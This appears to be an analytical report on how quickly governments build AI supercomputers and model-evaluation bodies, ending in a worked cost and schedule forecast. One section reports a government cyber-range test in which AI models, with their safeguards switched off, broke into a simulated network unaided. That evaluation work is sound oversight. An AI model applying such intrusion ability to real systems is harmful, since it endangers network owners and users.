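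The available power determined the size of the Bristol machine. The university had first proposed 3,000 processors, but the team designed to the 5-megawatt limit, and HPE and Nvidia fitted in 5,448. Liquid cooling helped. With it, cooling and other overheads add only about 6% to the power that the computer uses, whereas the university puts the figure for traditional air cooling at 90% to 100%. Of the 5 megawatts, this leaves about 4.7 for computing, compared with about 2.6 under air cooling.

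Bristol won the Isambard-AI project partly because it had spare power, so the project's record is a biased guide to how long a build would take at a site without a power connection.

Running tasks in parallel also creates a risk, because a delay in any one of them can delay the whole project. If the building, the computer and the power supply each have an 80% chance of being ready on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all three are ready is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If a prepaid connection ensures that the power supply is ready, the chance rises to 64%. In practice the delays are partly related, since a shortage of electricians can affect both the building and the power supply, so the true chance would be somewhat higher than this calculation gives.

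### Fast and late at the same time

London Economics praised the AI Research Resource for how quickly it was delivered. The University of Bristol similarly says that supercomputers of this size typically take three to five years from funding to deployment. When ministers announced the money, the university's *Unprecedented £225m investment to create UK's most powerful supercomputer in Bristol* (2023) said the machine would open in summer 2024. By January 2025 the university expected completion in summer 2025. The first users of the full machine therefore arrived about a year after the publicly announced date, although 22 months from contract to use is fast for a public project.

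Overrun statistics measure how far a project runs past its planned schedule rather than how long it takes, so they can't show whether public bodies build slowly. A team that plans 12 months and takes 18 is 50% late, but it takes half as long as a team that plans 36 months and finishes on time. Promising a later date also reduces the measured overrun without speeding up the work. If Bristol had promised August 2025 from the start, Isambard-AI would count as on time with the same opening date.

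Private AI companies have built much faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI says, it built the first stage of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, in 122 days. That stage held 100,000 Nvidia processors, about 18 times as many as Isambard-AI, and took less than a fifth of the time. In Abilene, Texas, builders broke ground on a much larger campus for OpenAI in June 2024, and Oracle, the cloud company that supplies its computing, was installing the first racks of processors a year later.

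xAI's 122 days are counted from the start of work on the site, whereas the 22 months for Isambard-AI are counted from the contract. The Bristol team needed only 15 days to go from an empty concrete base to a working first phase, so public projects can also do individual steps quickly. xAI also started with a disused factory and ran much of the site on mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid, which brought complaints about air pollution. A public university would find it hard to do the same. Even allowing generously for these differences, the private builds were several times faster for their size.

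Commercial AI data centres can be late. In November 2025 CoreWeave, which rents AI computing to OpenAI and others, lowered its revenue forecast for the year because a developer was late with a data centre. The following month Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some of its data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials. Oracle denied this and said there had been no delays to any site it needed to meet its contractual commitments.

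The CoreWeave case is the stronger evidence, since a company has good reason not to announce bad news about its own revenue. The Oracle report relied on unnamed people, and it and the denial could both be true, because a site can fall behind an internal plan without breaching a contract if the contract allows enough time. Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes, because private builders don't have to publish a baseline. No auditor tracks their projects as GAO tracks NSF's, so there is no reliable base rate of delays for private projects to compare with the public one.

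Private developers have put up buildings and installed chips and cooling in months when money and power were available, but this doesn't show that a public body could do the same by setting the same deadline. Delays at private sites affect public buyers more directly than fast builds do, because public and private projects need the same electricians, transformers and chips.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

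The AI Research Resource is the clearest test of whether one fast build can lead to a programme of them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), gives the resource's size at three dates. In July 2024 neither of its two machines, Isambard-AI and Dawn, was fully operational, though a few early users had access to about 400 Intel chips on Dawn, in Cambridge. By July 2025 Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn about 1,024 Intel chips, and the figures were the same in April 2026.

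The government wants at least twenty times the capacity by 2030. If the resource's capacity was unchanged in April 2026, it would have to double about every 13 months from then to reach the target by the end of 2030. Capacity will grow in jumps as each new machine opens, so a one-year delay to one large machine near the deadline could mean missing the target.

Reaching twenty times the capacity takes fewer than twenty times as many chips, because newer chips do more. Isambard-AI's 21 exaFLOPS are calculations on 8-bit numbers, and recent chips can work faster on 4-bit numbers, which are less precise. If the government counted 4-bit calculations towards the target, it could report a large increase without giving researchers as much extra capacity as the figure suggests. A fair comparison would use the same precision in 2030 as in 2025.

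DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from January, commits £2 billion to public compute, including up to £250 million set aside for cloud computing. According to Narayan, the £2 billion also has to cover the Edinburgh supercomputer. A government page, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, puts investment in the Isambard-AI and Dawn clusters at about £350 million by 2030.

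DSIT also promised to increase supercomputing capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026. The date was ambitious because the progress report gave it in January and said the government had yet to procure the equipment. On 25 August the official page, *AI Research Resource* (2026), still listed only Isambard-AI and Dawn as machines that users could apply for, even though officials had edited it that day to add the chipmaker AMD to a list of partners. This suggests that the extra capacity was late, but the page may have omitted capacity that was already running, and the expansion may have opened to some users first.

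Demand for the existing machines is meanwhile rising. Salmon reports that 43 universities had used the resource for 414 projects, and that capacity was sufficient during the period London Economics studied. London Economics later saw signs that the system was starting to constrain demand, as the government's Sovereign AI fund gave start-ups computing time on the same machines. Until new hardware opens, hours promised to start-ups are unavailable to universities and government testers.

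Forecasts of future demand are much less certain. Technopolis, another consultancy, estimated that British users need the equivalent of 33 to 40 billion hours a year on an Nvidia H100 chip, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate of current need. Isambard-AI's chips are similar to the H100, and running them all nonstop for a year would supply about 48 million hours, or roughly 0.1% of that need. Meeting 15% would take about a hundred such machines. The 15% may reflect users' answers to a survey rather than hours of computing, in which case national facilities supply far less than 15% of Britain's AI computing.

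## How model-evaluation capacity has been built

A new evaluation body doesn't have to wait for a building or a supercomputer, because its testers can start work in borrowed offices, on models that run on the developers' own computers. It ought therefore to produce something useful sooner than a construction project does. Britain, the United States and the EU have each set up such a body since 2023.

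### From announcement to first results

The British body began as a taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June, when by his account the department employed only one full-time researcher on the most advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and published its first evaluations in May 2024, covering five models it didn't name. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

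The White House announced an American institute in November 2023, inside the government's standards agency, and chose a director the following February. In November 2024, the institute published its first evaluation, a test of a model from the frontier lab Anthropic that it ran jointly with the British institute. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

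The European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024 and moved existing staff into it that June. The office spent much of its early effort on rules. Its first major product, published in July 2025, was a code of practice that tells developers of general-purpose models how they can comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Body | Announced | First leader or staff | First major public output | Time taken | Size |
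|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | April 2023 | June 2023 | Tests of five models, May 2024 | 13 months | £66m a year, over 100 technical staff |
| US centre | November 2023 | February 2024 | Joint test with the UK, November 2024 | 12 months | Up to $10m in its first year |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | June 2024 | Code of practice, July 2025 | 18 months | More than 140 staff planned in 2024 |

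The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised the institute a further £120 million in October 2026. Spread over three years, that would raise its annual budget by about 60%. The size of the American centre is harder to establish. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, calls it "tiny". The EU office is part of the Commission, so it has no separate budget comparable to the British one.

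The first evaluation took twelve or thirteen months, no faster than the first phase of Isambard-AI, which was running tests on site about a year after the March 2023 review that recommended the machine. The full Isambard-AI opened more than two years after that review, and the Edinburgh supercomputer should open almost five years after the same review. The first phase, with 3% of Isambard-AI's processors, is a fairer comparison than either full machine because a first evaluation is only a small part of a testing body's work.

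The starting date matters here too. The British body published its first evaluations six months after it became an institute in November 2023. Counting to publication also makes the bodies look slower than they were, since testers can brief ministers and developers privately long before they publish.

Later evaluation bodies should be able to start faster than the first ones did, because they can copy existing software, which takes far less time than getting a grid connection. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Several of them use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations.

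Forecasters cannot derive an overrun from any of this. Measuring one for the British institute would require an approved date for reaching a certain size, and governments seldom set that kind of baseline for an organisation, though they do for buildings. Forecasters can still estimate which of the institute's inputs will run short first.

### The scarcest input sets the limit

Staff, model access, computing and secure premises are poor substitutes for one another, so to a first approximation

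evaluations per year = the smallest number that staff, access, computing and premises would each allow

Suppose a body has enough staff for 30 thorough evaluations a year, and computing and premises for far more, but developers give it early access to only 12 models (all invented figures). It can evaluate only those 12 before release. Hiring 50% more staff would let it study each model more closely or test more models after release, but it would still evaluate only 12 before release. The extra £120 million can buy staff and computing for the British institute, but it can't directly buy early access.

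### Staff

People who can test the most advanced models can also get jobs building them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, while Anthropic advertised research posts in London at more than £200,000, plus shares.

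A lack of money alone probably doesn't explain why the pay gap persists. Paying each of 100 technical staff another £100,000 a year would directly cost the institute £10 million, or 15% of its present budget. It would be much harder to reconcile such salaries with those in the rest of the civil service. Some people accept lower pay because the work interests them or they want governments to understand the risks. By mid-2026 the institute's senior staff included Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, who had both led teams at OpenAI. But these well-known recruits don't show how many people turned the institute down or how long other staff will stay.

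The National Quantum Computing Centre is the best warning from the science record that secure funding and a good building don't exempt a facility from general limits on headcount. The National Audit Office found that the government adapted its usual processes to set the centre up quickly. In July 2025 the Treasury approved a ten-year budget of at least £287 million for the centre, one of only two programmes under the department with money promised for so long. But its parent council's year-long hiring freeze still applied to the centre.

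A simple calculation shows why a freeze does lasting damage. Each year,

staff next year = staff now + people hired − people who leave

Suppose a body has 100 technical staff, hires 30 a year and loses 20% of the staff it had at the start of each year (invented figures again). After three years it would have about 124. If it can't hire at all in the first year, it falls to 80, then recovers to 94 in the second year and 105 in the third. Two years after the freeze ends, it is still 19 people short of where it would have been. Under the formula, growth stops at 150 people (30 ÷ 0.2), when the number leaving each year equals the number hired. To grow beyond that, the body has to hire faster or persuade people to stay longer.

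The British institute may be near such a ceiling, but the public figures are too vague to tell, since they would fit either 105 people or 190. In mid-2026 the institute described itself as having "100+" technical staff. That October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), spoke of "over a hundred" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

Construction statistics are little help in forecasting model-evaluation capacity. The quantum centre is a fairer comparison than a telescope, and a regulator that competes with banks for analysts might be even better.

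### Access to models

Unlike telescopes, model-evaluation bodies may need a company's permission to do their work. The British institute needs frontier labs' permission to test a model before release, because it has no legal power to compel them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Its American counterpart also relies on agreements with developers. The EU AI Office, however, can demand access to general-purpose models under the AI Act.

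In September 2026 the British institute lost some of its access because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The loss was unrelated to the institute's performance. The stated reason, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

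The White House then reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported this on 12 October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

A 17-day interruption would hardly matter in a construction project, but it could take up the whole window for testing a model before release. That November, the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from the 10th to the 13th, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. With an interruption that long, the institute might have been able to test only the released version, too late for the results to affect the release.

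### Computing

Testers don't need expensive chips of their own when they send tasks over a connection to a model that the developer runs. They pay for usage, which can come to a few thousand dollars for a serious evaluation.

Evaluators need their own hardware to study a model's internals, train experimental versions, or run a model that anyone can download. A late supercomputer therefore harms this work more than it harms testing before release.

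The British institute reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the AI Research Resource and the exascale programme. Most of that can't exist yet, because the Edinburgh machine hasn't opened and the two existing AI Research Resource clusters cost far less. The delivery record of public computers applies directly to the institute's computing, since it will be waiting for the same machines as other users.

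### Secure premises

Testers may handle unreleased models or discover that a model gives real help with a biological weapon. Both situations require controlled rooms and networks, and some staff need security clearance. The comparison with science facilities is fairest here, although fitting out a secure office is a much smaller job than constructing the American nuclear buildings that ran years late.

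A body that needs its own laboratory is more like a typical science project. The Treasury's October 2026 package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, meant to detect and monitor biological threats using AI. If this requires new laboratories, a forecaster should estimate its opening date from the record for buildings and laboratories, rather than from the speed of the AI Security Institute. The lab will also receive credits worth up to £200 million, twice the public funding, for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even with its own premises, it will depend on the companies for much of what it runs.

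### A test that lasted one round

The institute's most prominent result so far came on 1 December 2026 and concerned Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range yet. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers use to see whether a model can break in. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security authority, reviewed the design.

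*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed the test without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429 and 42.6 hours. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

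Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still pass all twelve about one time in twenty (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). But even 78% would be remarkable on a network on which OpenAI's earlier model had failed completely.

The result has important limits. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is sensible for measuring capability, but a member of the public using the released model wouldn't get the same help. Nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls a "head start".

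The error makes it hard to say how the models would have done on the network as designed. It affects the comparison between models less, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed. The error also shows that tests need commissioning, as computers do. Five months of work and an outside review of the design did not prevent it, and a team testing a model in the days before its launch has little time to find such a mistake.

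Most of the effort seems to go into building the range rather than into the runs. Twelve runs at around $168 each cost about $2,000. If five specialists who each cost £120,000 a year had worked on the range for five months (the team size and duration are guesses), their time would have cost £250,000. On those figures, doubling the number of runs would add only about $2,000, while building a second range would take another team or another five months.

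### Tests can arrive too late

The institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a small and weakly defended company network. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 soon became the second. A newer version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the first version. It also completed a second range, built around an industrial control system, that no model had completed before, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Completing the second range is better evidence of progress than the increase from 3 to 6, which could easily be luck with only ten attempts each.

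The institute built harder ranges after April, and by mid-November a model had beaten the hardest, Zero Energy, in every run. Zero Energy took five of those roughly seven months to build, so it can have been ready for only two or three months before it was out of date as a measure of the most capable models. The designers of the next range may have to aim for a still harder test from the start. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the speed of progress had surprised the institute.

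For a test, then, the relevant sum is

useful life = time until the best models pass it every time − time needed to build it

with both times counted from the day that design begins. Zero Energy's useful life was about 7 − 5, or two months. A delay of three months would have made it negative, and the range would have opened after models existed that could beat it at the first attempt. The same three months would have taken 5% off the five-year life of a supercomputer. This is a much less forgiving kind of lateness, and no table of construction overruns includes it.

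Zero Energy measured a large jump between a model that always failed it and a successor that always passed. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to place both newer models in its "Critical" category of cyber risk. Cost and time still distinguish models once the pass rate reaches 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 40% of the money and 36% of the time that GPT-6 Astra did. The institute can also use the range to check safeguards or to find out when cheaper models catch up, but the range can no longer show how far the best models are from the limit of their abilities.

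One response is to build several tests before they are needed, including some that seem absurdly hard, though this means spending scarce staff time on tests that may measure the wrong things. Another is to make tests adjustable, for example by adding live defenders to an existing network. Either is probably cheaper than starting a new test each time models beat the last one.

### Legal deadlines

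Governments have begun to set deadlines for testing or auditing advanced models, but in most cases the party that must do the work is not a public body.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that release the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, may also run its own evaluations or appoint independent experts to do so, but the law doesn't require it to test every model. In 2025 the Office invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with evaluations, which suggests that it doesn't plan to rely only on its own staff.

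New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The framework describes how the company assesses and limits severe risks, so developers still do the testing. State officials will need enough expertise to read the frameworks critically, which takes far fewer people than repeating the tests.

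Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors must be independent of the developer but needn't be civil servants. An auditor may check whether a company followed its own procedures without running the model, so a clean audit would not necessarily mean that anyone outside the company had evaluated what the model can do.

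The start of 2028 is just under 13 months away, about as long as the British taskforce took to publish its first evaluations. An audit firm that waits for final guidance before hiring probably won't be ready by then. One that begins hiring now could be, if it moves as fast as the taskforce, which had £100 million and the prime minister's attention.

These laws could worsen the public bodies' staffing problem before they relieve it. Audit firms will want people who have tested frontier models, and government institutes are an obvious place to find them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain's AI assurance sector, which covers everything from testing to certification, already has 12,500 jobs. Probably only a small share of those workers could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the AI Security Institute to help private firms become trusted providers,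 and the national accreditation service to certify firms that meet the institute's requirements. This could relieve the institute of routine work, but it would first have to spare staff to write the requirements.

Britain has no equivalent deadline. Narayan has said that the government will legislate "wherever necessary", but for now the institute's access depends on goodwill.

### How much the quick start proves

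Supporters of these bodies can point to the British institute, which grew from one researcher to more than a hundred technical staff in about three years. It survived the change of government in 2024, which the first exascale project did not, and a later government has increased its funding. The National Audit Office, looking mainly at the quantum centre, concluded that the British government can act quickly where technology moves fast and the stakes are high. Cost may explain some of this record, because at £66 million a year the institute is cheap enough to start without a long approval process, and cancelling it would save little.

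The American record is worse. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported the resignation of the centre's head in July 2026. By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. Officials there had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. A Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), argued that the government must rebuild its expertise. The centre may still be doing good work in private that officials can use, but outside researchers can't check unpublished results, and forecasters can't tell whether the centre's capacity is growing or shrinking.

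In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would make the centre more secure by establishing it in law and authorising funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The authorisation would not itself provide the money, as the unfinished history of NAIRR shows.

This evidence suggests that governments can start testing as quickly as optimists expect, but will find it harder to continue steadily than optimists assume. Two countries founded similar institutes within days of each other and now have very different capacity, more because of politics than technical difficulty. A forecast for a new evaluation body could reasonably allow about a year to its first published results. It should separately account for the risk of losing access, a leader or the freedom to hire, since all three have happened to comparable public bodies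 within a few years of their founding.

Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors to cover thousands of mills. He called that a modest beginning, insufficient for the scale of the challenge. The comparison suits an institute of about a hundred specialists fairly well, except that the inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills.

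## A worked forecast for two public projects

Two invented projects illustrate how to forecast from the records of costs, waits and hiring. One is a £750 million AI computing facility with a three-year build. The other is an evaluation centre that needs 200 specialists and a secure computer room.

The facility resembles the second £750 million supercomputer that British ministers promised in June 2026, in addition to the one in Edinburgh. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £400 million of the budget for next-generation AI chips, including £150 million for novel designs. Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) gives 2030 as the deployment year.

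### The facility's plan

Everything in this list is an assumption.

1. The £750 million covers the building, power and cooling (£200 million), the computer (£400 million), software and integration (£80 million) and a reserve (£70 million). Running costs are extra.
2. Ministers promise the facility in January 2027, with the money already in the budget, and plan to sign a contract 12 months later.
3. Construction takes 36 months, from the contract until engineers switch on the full machine.
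4. Commissioning takes another 3 months, until outside researchers can run their own work.
5. Other centres already run the same chips and network at full scale.
6. The facility keeps all its planned processors, so higher costs don't turn into scope cuts.

On this plan researchers get access after 51 months, in April 2031.

### Cost

Dividing the latest cost by the baseline gives a ratio for each of the 23 projects on DOE's list that the department didn't cancel. From lowest to highest, the ratios are:

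0.58, 0.70, 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 1.00 (six projects), 1.02, 1.04, 1.08, 1.10, 1.27, 1.29, 1.43, 1.58, 1.68

The median is the 12th ratio, 1.00. The 80th percentile is the 19th ratio, 1.27, because 80% of 23 is 18.4, which rounds up to 19. The 90th percentile is the 21st, 1.43. DOE's baselines include contingency, so the ratios apply to the whole £750 million. They give a P50 of £750 million, a P80 of £954 million and a P90 of £1,074 million.

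The P80 depends on the rounding rule because no project falls between 1.10 and 1.27. Most spreadsheets interpolate between neighbouring values and would return 1.21, or £904 million. The small sample is a bigger source of uncertainty. If the 23 projects were a random draw from all similar projects, the range from the 15th ratio to the 23rd would contain the true 80th percentile about 97% of the time. That range is 1.02 to 1.68, or £765 million to £1,263 million. About £950 million is a reasonable single figure, but the true P80 could be well above or below it.

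Using IT projects as the reference class gives a similar P80 but a much worse tail. Published IT overruns exclude contingency, so the uplift applies to the £680 million excluding the reserve. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* gives IT projects a median cost overrun of zero and an 80th percentile of 50%, which makes the P50 £680 million and the P80 £1,020 million. The British IT projects alone would give a P80 of £884 million. All these uplifts assume an estimate from the final business case. If ministers announced a figure from the earliest business case, the 80th percentile for IT is 111% and the P80 rises to £1,435 million.

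Budzier and Flyvbjerg give better data on the tail of large cost overruns, which is fatter for IT than for any other project type that Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared. Of 1,355 public-sector IT projects, 18% overran by more than 25%, and the median overrun among those was 130%. About 9% of all the projects therefore cost at least 2.3 times their estimate. At 2.3 times its estimate, this facility would cost £1,564 million, almost £500 million more than the P90 from DOE's list.

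Australian infrastructure projects provide a check on the width of the range. Infrastructure Magazine's *Getting infrastructure megaproject cost estimates right* reports that recent business cases generally put the P90 about 7% above the P50, but that the actual gap averaged 49% among projects completed over the past two decades. The gap in DOE's list is 43%, much closer to the Australian outcomes than to the business cases. A sponsor who put this facility's P90 at £800 million would be understating the risk of overrun in the same way as those business cases.

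The funder must decide how much risk to accept. The Australian Department of Finance's *Defining P50 and P80* requires a P50 estimate at the first stage of approval and a P80 estimate at the second. If the British finance ministry followed the second rule, it would set aside about £200 million on top of the announced £750 million, preferably outside the project team's control.

### Construction time

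All 11 of DOE's shorter projects finished no more than 12 months late, and 6 of its 12 longer ones overran by no more than 20%. The facility's three-year build puts it with the shorter projects, but its cost of about $1 billion puts it with the longer ones, since that would be six times the $167 million baseline of the largest shorter project. The choice of comparison group also affects the cost forecast, because the 80th percentile of the cost ratio is 1.00 for the shorter projects and 1.29 for the longer ones.

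A record of 11 successes in 11 could come from a true success rate below 100%. At a rate of 76%, a run of 11 successes would still happen about one time in 20 (0.76^11 ≈ 0.05). Statisticians call 76% the one-sided 95% lower bound because the run would be rarer at any lower rate. The bound has only one side because a sample without failures can't rule out a rate of 100%.

Six successes in 12 give a two-sided 95% interval of 21% to 79% for the true success rate. If the true rate were 21%, six or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and six or fewer would be equally rare if it were 79%. The interval excludes near-certain success and near-certain failure, but the true rate could still be well above or below 50%.

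The difference between the two groups is still probably real, although part of it comes from the looser test for short projects. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 23 projects, the chance that all six would be longer projects would be about 1%. These calculations treat the projects as independent, but several share a site, and two of the six failures are nearly identical works at oil reserves, so the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest.

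A base rate can also change quickly as projects enter and leave the sample. DOE's success rate for cost and scope always covers three fiscal years. The *FY2025 Q3 Project Management Performance Metrics Report* forecast a rate of 86% for fiscal 2025, but the *FY2025 Q4 Project Management Performance Metrics Report* recorded 78%. DOE (2026) gave two forecasts for fiscal 2026, 73% and 71%. A forecaster still using the 86% about a year later would have been 15 percentage points above the lower of these.

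It is fair to assume a 75% chance that construction of this facility finishes no more than 12 months late, which is close to the combined schedule record of 17 successes in 23 (74%). The shorter projects alone could support an estimate of 90%, and the longer ones alone could support 50%.

### Combining the stages

The opening date depends on the wait for a contract and any delays in construction or commissioning. The chances below are judgements based on the record, and they assume that ministers don't cancel the project.

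| Stage | Possible results in months, with their chances | P50 | P80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the contract | 9 (20%), 15 (35%), 21 (30%), 36 (15%) | 15 | 21 |
| Construction delay | 0 (20%), 6 (35%), 12 (20%), 18 (15%), 30 (10%) | 6 | 18 |
| Commissioning delay | 0 (40%), 3 (30%), 9 (15%), 15 (15%) | 3 | 9 |

The completed waits for public computing contracts were 8, 13 and 21 months, and EPCC's schedule for the Edinburgh machine implies about 20. The 36-month result allows for the possibility that the budget is less secure than ministers said.

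The commissioning figures rely on the assumption that other centres have already run the chips and network. Without that assumption, they would be too optimistic, since ARCHER2 opened 16 months after its first cabinets arrived. Non-technical problems can also delay commissioning. GAO reports that NASA's radar satellite with India needed two extra months of commissioning because a gap in government funding had held up a review.

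Planned construction and commissioning take 39 months together, so

months to first use = 39 + wait for the contract + construction delay + commissioning delay

The table allows 80 combinations (4 × 5 × 4). If the stages are independent, the chance of each combination is the product of its parts. A 15-month wait, a 6-month construction delay and no commissioning delay, for example, has a chance of 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.40, or 4.9%, and leads to first use after 60 months. Sorting all 80 by length and adding up their chances gives the forecast:

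- P50: 69 months, or October 2032
- P80: 84 months, or January 2034
- P90: 90 months, or July 2034
- Chance of opening by April 2031, as planned: 3%

Adding the P80 of each stage gives a different answer, 87 months (39 + 21 + 18 + 9), and the facility has an 87% chance of opening by then. The wait and commissioning each have a 15% chance of going worse than their P80, and construction has a 10% chance. Several stages seldom go that badly in the same project, so a better result in one stage usually offsets at least part of a bad result in another.

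Adding the medians causes a larger error in the opposite direction. They sum to 63 months, but the facility has only a 31% chance of opening that soon. Stages can run very late but can't finish very early, and at least one of the three has a good chance of running very late. A planner who adds up each team's honest median estimate will therefore still be too optimistic.

Costs behave the same way. In *The Percentile Problem*, Cincotta (2008) added the P80s of five independent programmes and found that the sum was at about the 98th percentile of their combined cost. The percentile depends on the number of programmes, and for three equal ones with bell-shaped distributions it would be the 93rd. Cincotta calculated that budgeting each of the five at its 66th percentile would be enough to reach a P80 for the whole. He still advised agencies to keep budgeting at P80, because their estimates were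 usually too low.

Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation when there are more parts or smoother distributions. It samples combinations at random instead of listing them all. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* works through an example for a fleet of 32 drones. The most likely costs of the seven parts add up to $2.47 billion, but the simulation gives a 15% chance of staying within that sum. The P50 is $2.61 billion and the P80 is $2.79 billion.

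Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation, because a spending squeeze could delay the contract and then slow the building work. If the three stages were perfectly correlated, so that a project with a long wait always had an equally slow build and commissioning, each percentile of the total would be the sum of the same percentiles for the stages. The P50 would fall to 63 months and the P80 would rise only to 87. The largest change would be in the P90, which would rise from 90 months to 108.

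Cost and time are also linked, because a late project has to keep paying its staff and suppliers. A seven-month delay to the Orion crew capsule cost NASA $261 million, according to GAO. The chance that the facility meets both its P80 budget and its P80 date is therefore between 64% (0.8 × 0.8), if the two are unrelated, and 80%, if it always misses both or neither.

The planned length of the build affects the result more than any of this. On the same assumptions, a project promised in June 2026, as the real British machine was, would have about an 8% chance of opening by the end of 2030. If its build took 18 months instead of 36, the chance would be 56%. A build that short is plausible where a site already has power, since Edinburgh plans to take only about a year from choosing a supplier to opening the service. The novel chips in the real machine make a short build less likely.

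### Cancellation

Cancellation needs its own probability, because treating it as a very long delay would distort every percentile. DOE cancelled 1 of its 24 projects (4%), but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate as high as 21%. GAO's latest audit of NASA covers 18 projects in development. NASA cancelled one of them and stopped or paused three more, which is 22% in about a year, though the four were not independent because three belonged to the same Moon programme.

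A threat of cancellation is much weaker evidence than a cancellation. The White House proposed ending 19 of NASA's 36 major projects in its budget request for fiscal year 2026, but Congress then kept the agency's funding roughly level.

We assume a 15% chance that the government cancels the facility before the contract and, if it doesn't, a 5% chance that it cancels afterwards. The first risk is higher because cancelling is cheaper before the contract, as Britain's first exascale project showed. The chance that the facility ever opens is therefore 0.85 × 0.95, or 81%. Including the risk of cancellation lowers the chance that it opens within 84 months from about 82% to 67%.

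With the risk of cancellation included, the government would not have an 80% chance of a working facility until January 2036, a wait of 108 months. If the total risk of cancellation were above 20%, the chance would never reach 80%. A sponsor who announces a P80 date should therefore say whether it includes the risk of cancellation.

Deep budget cuts are an outcome between delay and cancellation. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that about half of public-sector IT projects had lost an average of 75% of their budget over four years. The share is approximate because the categories in their table total 110%. A facility that lost most of its money might still open on time, but with far fewer processors than the forecast assumes.

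### The same facility in three reference classes

The stage-by-stage forecast mixes several kinds of evidence. Using one kind at a time shows how much the forecast depends on which is chosen. The times below run from the contract to first use, a period planned at 39 months.

| Reference class | Cost, P50 | Cost, P80 | Time, P50 | Time, P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large science instruments | Under £863m | £863m or more | 73 months | 84 months |
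| Public computers | No usable data | No usable data | 51 months | 57 months |
| IT, all countries | £680m | £1,020m | 39 months | 62 months |
| IT, UK only | £680m | £884m | 59 months | 94 months |
| Stage-by-stage forecast, with DOE costs | £750m | £954m | 54 months | 60 months |

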